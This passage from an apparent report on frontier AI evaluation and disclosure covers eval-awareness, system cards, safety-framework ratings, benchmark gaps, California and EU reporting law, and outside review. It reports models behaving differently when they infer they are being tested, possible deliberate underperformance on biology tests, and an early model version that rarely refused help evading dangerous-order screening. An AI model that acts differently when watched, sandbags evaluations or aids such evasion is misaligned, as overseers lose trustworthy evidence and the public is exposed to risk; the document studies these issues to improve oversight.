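Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better, though. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. In the tests, an agent doing a long task ran into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

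Hsu and Arnesen then told models that they were being evaluated, which made no significant difference to performance. Telling them the purpose of the test did change performance, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. For example, a model told that it is taking a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in normal use.

The two findings may be compatible, although they look contradictory. The sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour mentioned a test of how agents behave, a fairly strong hint about the test's purpose. On this reading, the model's behaviour depends on what it infers the examiner wants, and a developer can't correct for awareness of being tested just by assuming that every score is too favourable.

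Anthropic measures awareness more directly, by having an investigator examine the model's internal state during automated audits. The Mythos 5.2 card reported that in 43% of transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's choices, or in which direction.

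The missing estimate could matter a great deal. Suppose an audit finds bad behaviour in 2% of all transcripts, and every case falls in the 57% where awareness made no difference. The rate among those 57% is about 3.5% (2 ÷ 0.57). If they are the better guide to ordinary use, the 2% figure understates the problem by nearly half. It would overstate the problem if the bad behaviour were concentrated in the other 43%.

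The problem is worse for tests of dangerous abilities, because a test can rule out an ability only if the model tries its best. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than earlier models on some biology tests, and Mowshowitz worries that a model might be holding back, though he has no particular evidence that this one did. In its August risk assessment, Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that awareness is more common than it believes.

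Better disguised tests will help only until models learn to recognise those too. Tracking the gap between tests and real use, which Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI is starting to do, seems more promising. If a system card gave this gap beside each score, readers could judge how far to trust the score. But the comparison can't help much with a first release, because there is no real use to measure yet.

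### Grading the frameworks

Outsiders can also grade the policies themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 study that quotes Amazon's launch procedure, scored twelve policies. Its criteria come from ordinary risk management and fall under four headings: how a developer identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them, and who oversees the process. The raters weighted the criteria and combined the scores into a percentage for each policy.

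The median framework scored about 18%. A developer that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, triple the median, so impossible standards are unlikely to be the only reason for the low scores. The remaining 46% may include both good practices that AI companies have neglected and practices from older industries that don't yet work for AI, such as reliably estimating the chance of a rare disaster.

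Developers generally didn't state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or name the level of ability at which they would pause development. Amazon's policy usefully names the people who are told about a bad result, but without a stated tolerance, outsiders can't tell whether those people made their decision in line with the policy.

A rating of this kind measures what a company has written. Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months, and reading its policy would not have revealed this. OpenAI paused training in September 2026, although its written cyber levels didn't require that pause. A company's conduct can therefore be better or worse than its score suggests, though a vague policy gives it more room to behave badly without anyone noticing.

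The total also depends on how much weight each criterion gets. A company can earn points for committees and reporting lines while leaving its launch conditions vague, so a reader who cares mostly about those conditions is better off looking at those criteria separately. The scores are also a year old. Anthropic has since revised its whole framework, and Google DeepMind and xAI have revised theirs too.

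### What the tests cover

Even a full set of cards would leave large gaps. Reuel and colleagues rated the detail of developers' release reports and also read evaluations that others published after release. They found that academics and non-profit groups covered bias, harmful content and uneven performance more widely and rigorously than the developers did. An outsider may therefore learn more about bias from independent tests than from the card, although these tests arrive after the launch decision.

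Independent researchers can test a model for stereotypes, but only the developer knows where the training data came from, what the model cost to build and how the company treated the people who moderated its content.

Public tests are also badly matched to the risks lawmakers chose. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. On average, more than half of the relevant questions were about hallucination. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own, the abilities most closely connected with loss of control.

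The study covers public benchmarks as they stood in 2025, and developers had private tests for some of these abilities. A language model sorted the questions, so some may be in the wrong group, but such errors are unlikely to explain a complete absence. In practice, outsiders have plenty of tools for checking whether a model makes things up but very few for checking the ratings that determine whether it launches. For those ratings, they have to trust the developer or find someone with inside access.

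### Reporting duties and enforcement

California and the EU legally require some of this reporting, but for different readers. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. In the report, the developer must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk.

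These duties would have changed some of the events of 2025. California defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a company can't avoid the duty by deciding that its new model isn't at the frontier, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. A model trained below the legal minimum would still be exempt. A three-week delay like Google's would be hard to defend unless the company could show that an early release didn't count as deployment.

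Other reports under SB 53 go to the state, not the public. Developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. System cards mostly don't cover these risks, because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it.

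In Europe, the main reader is the European Commission's AI Office. A developer that signs the Code of Practice gives the office a detailed report on each model, including why it considers the risk acceptable. The developer has to publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so officials can see much more than the public. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, so it must meet the AI Act's obligations without using the Code.

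Both laws cover the top rows of the table much better than the bottom rows. A developer could omit bias from its system card and still meet its duty under the California law.

Neither regime appears to have produced a public penalty by early December 2026. California's attorney general had made no public finding on the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, and the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only in August. So far the laws have mainly affected what companies publish. It is too early to call them ineffective, because there has been no public test of what happens to a company that publishes something wrong.

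### Secrecy and outside review

Developers have several reasons for withholding detail, some of them very good. Publishing test questions on biological weapons could help an attacker, and future models might learn the answers in training, which would make the test unreliable. Anthropic redacted METR's October assessment on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That reason is weaker because the redaction protects the company's competitive position as well as public safety, and readers can't separate the two.

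SB 53 lets a company remove from its published documents trade secrets and material that would endanger public safety or security. The company must describe, as far as it can, what kind of material it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. An investigator could then compare the published and full versions.

The usual answer to secrecy is to let a trusted outsider examine the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case where this worked well. SecureBio received access on 26 October, three weeks before release, and tested several versions of the model with different safeguards switched on or off. In one test, it asked for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. With the outer layer of filters disabled, an early version rarely refused.

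SecureBio reported this on 30 October. OpenAI supplied new versions on 6 November, and an updated version refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report a week later, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the public might never have encountered the weakness. But the model's own refusals are the backup if someone gets past the filters, and the outside test led OpenAI to repair them before launch.

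An outsider who read only the finished model's scores would have seen nothing wrong. Reports like SecureBio's, which record a failure between the first test and the release, are rare. They show that a release gate, or something like one, was operating.

Outside review also has limits that readers should look for. METR (2026) contributed a summary to the Mythos 5.2 card under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic had the same right to edit the text as it had for Mythos 5.1. METR's observations dated from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. It had used the model through an ordinary programming interface and had received some information from the company. METR directs readers to its later assessment, which drew on far more internal evidence.

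Without publishing their dangerous questions, companies could disclose how many questions a test contains, what score would have triggered a higher rating, whether an outsider has seen the full set, and how old the tested version was. Anthropic did part of this in 2025, when it published the limits for its biology trial but kept the scenarios secret.
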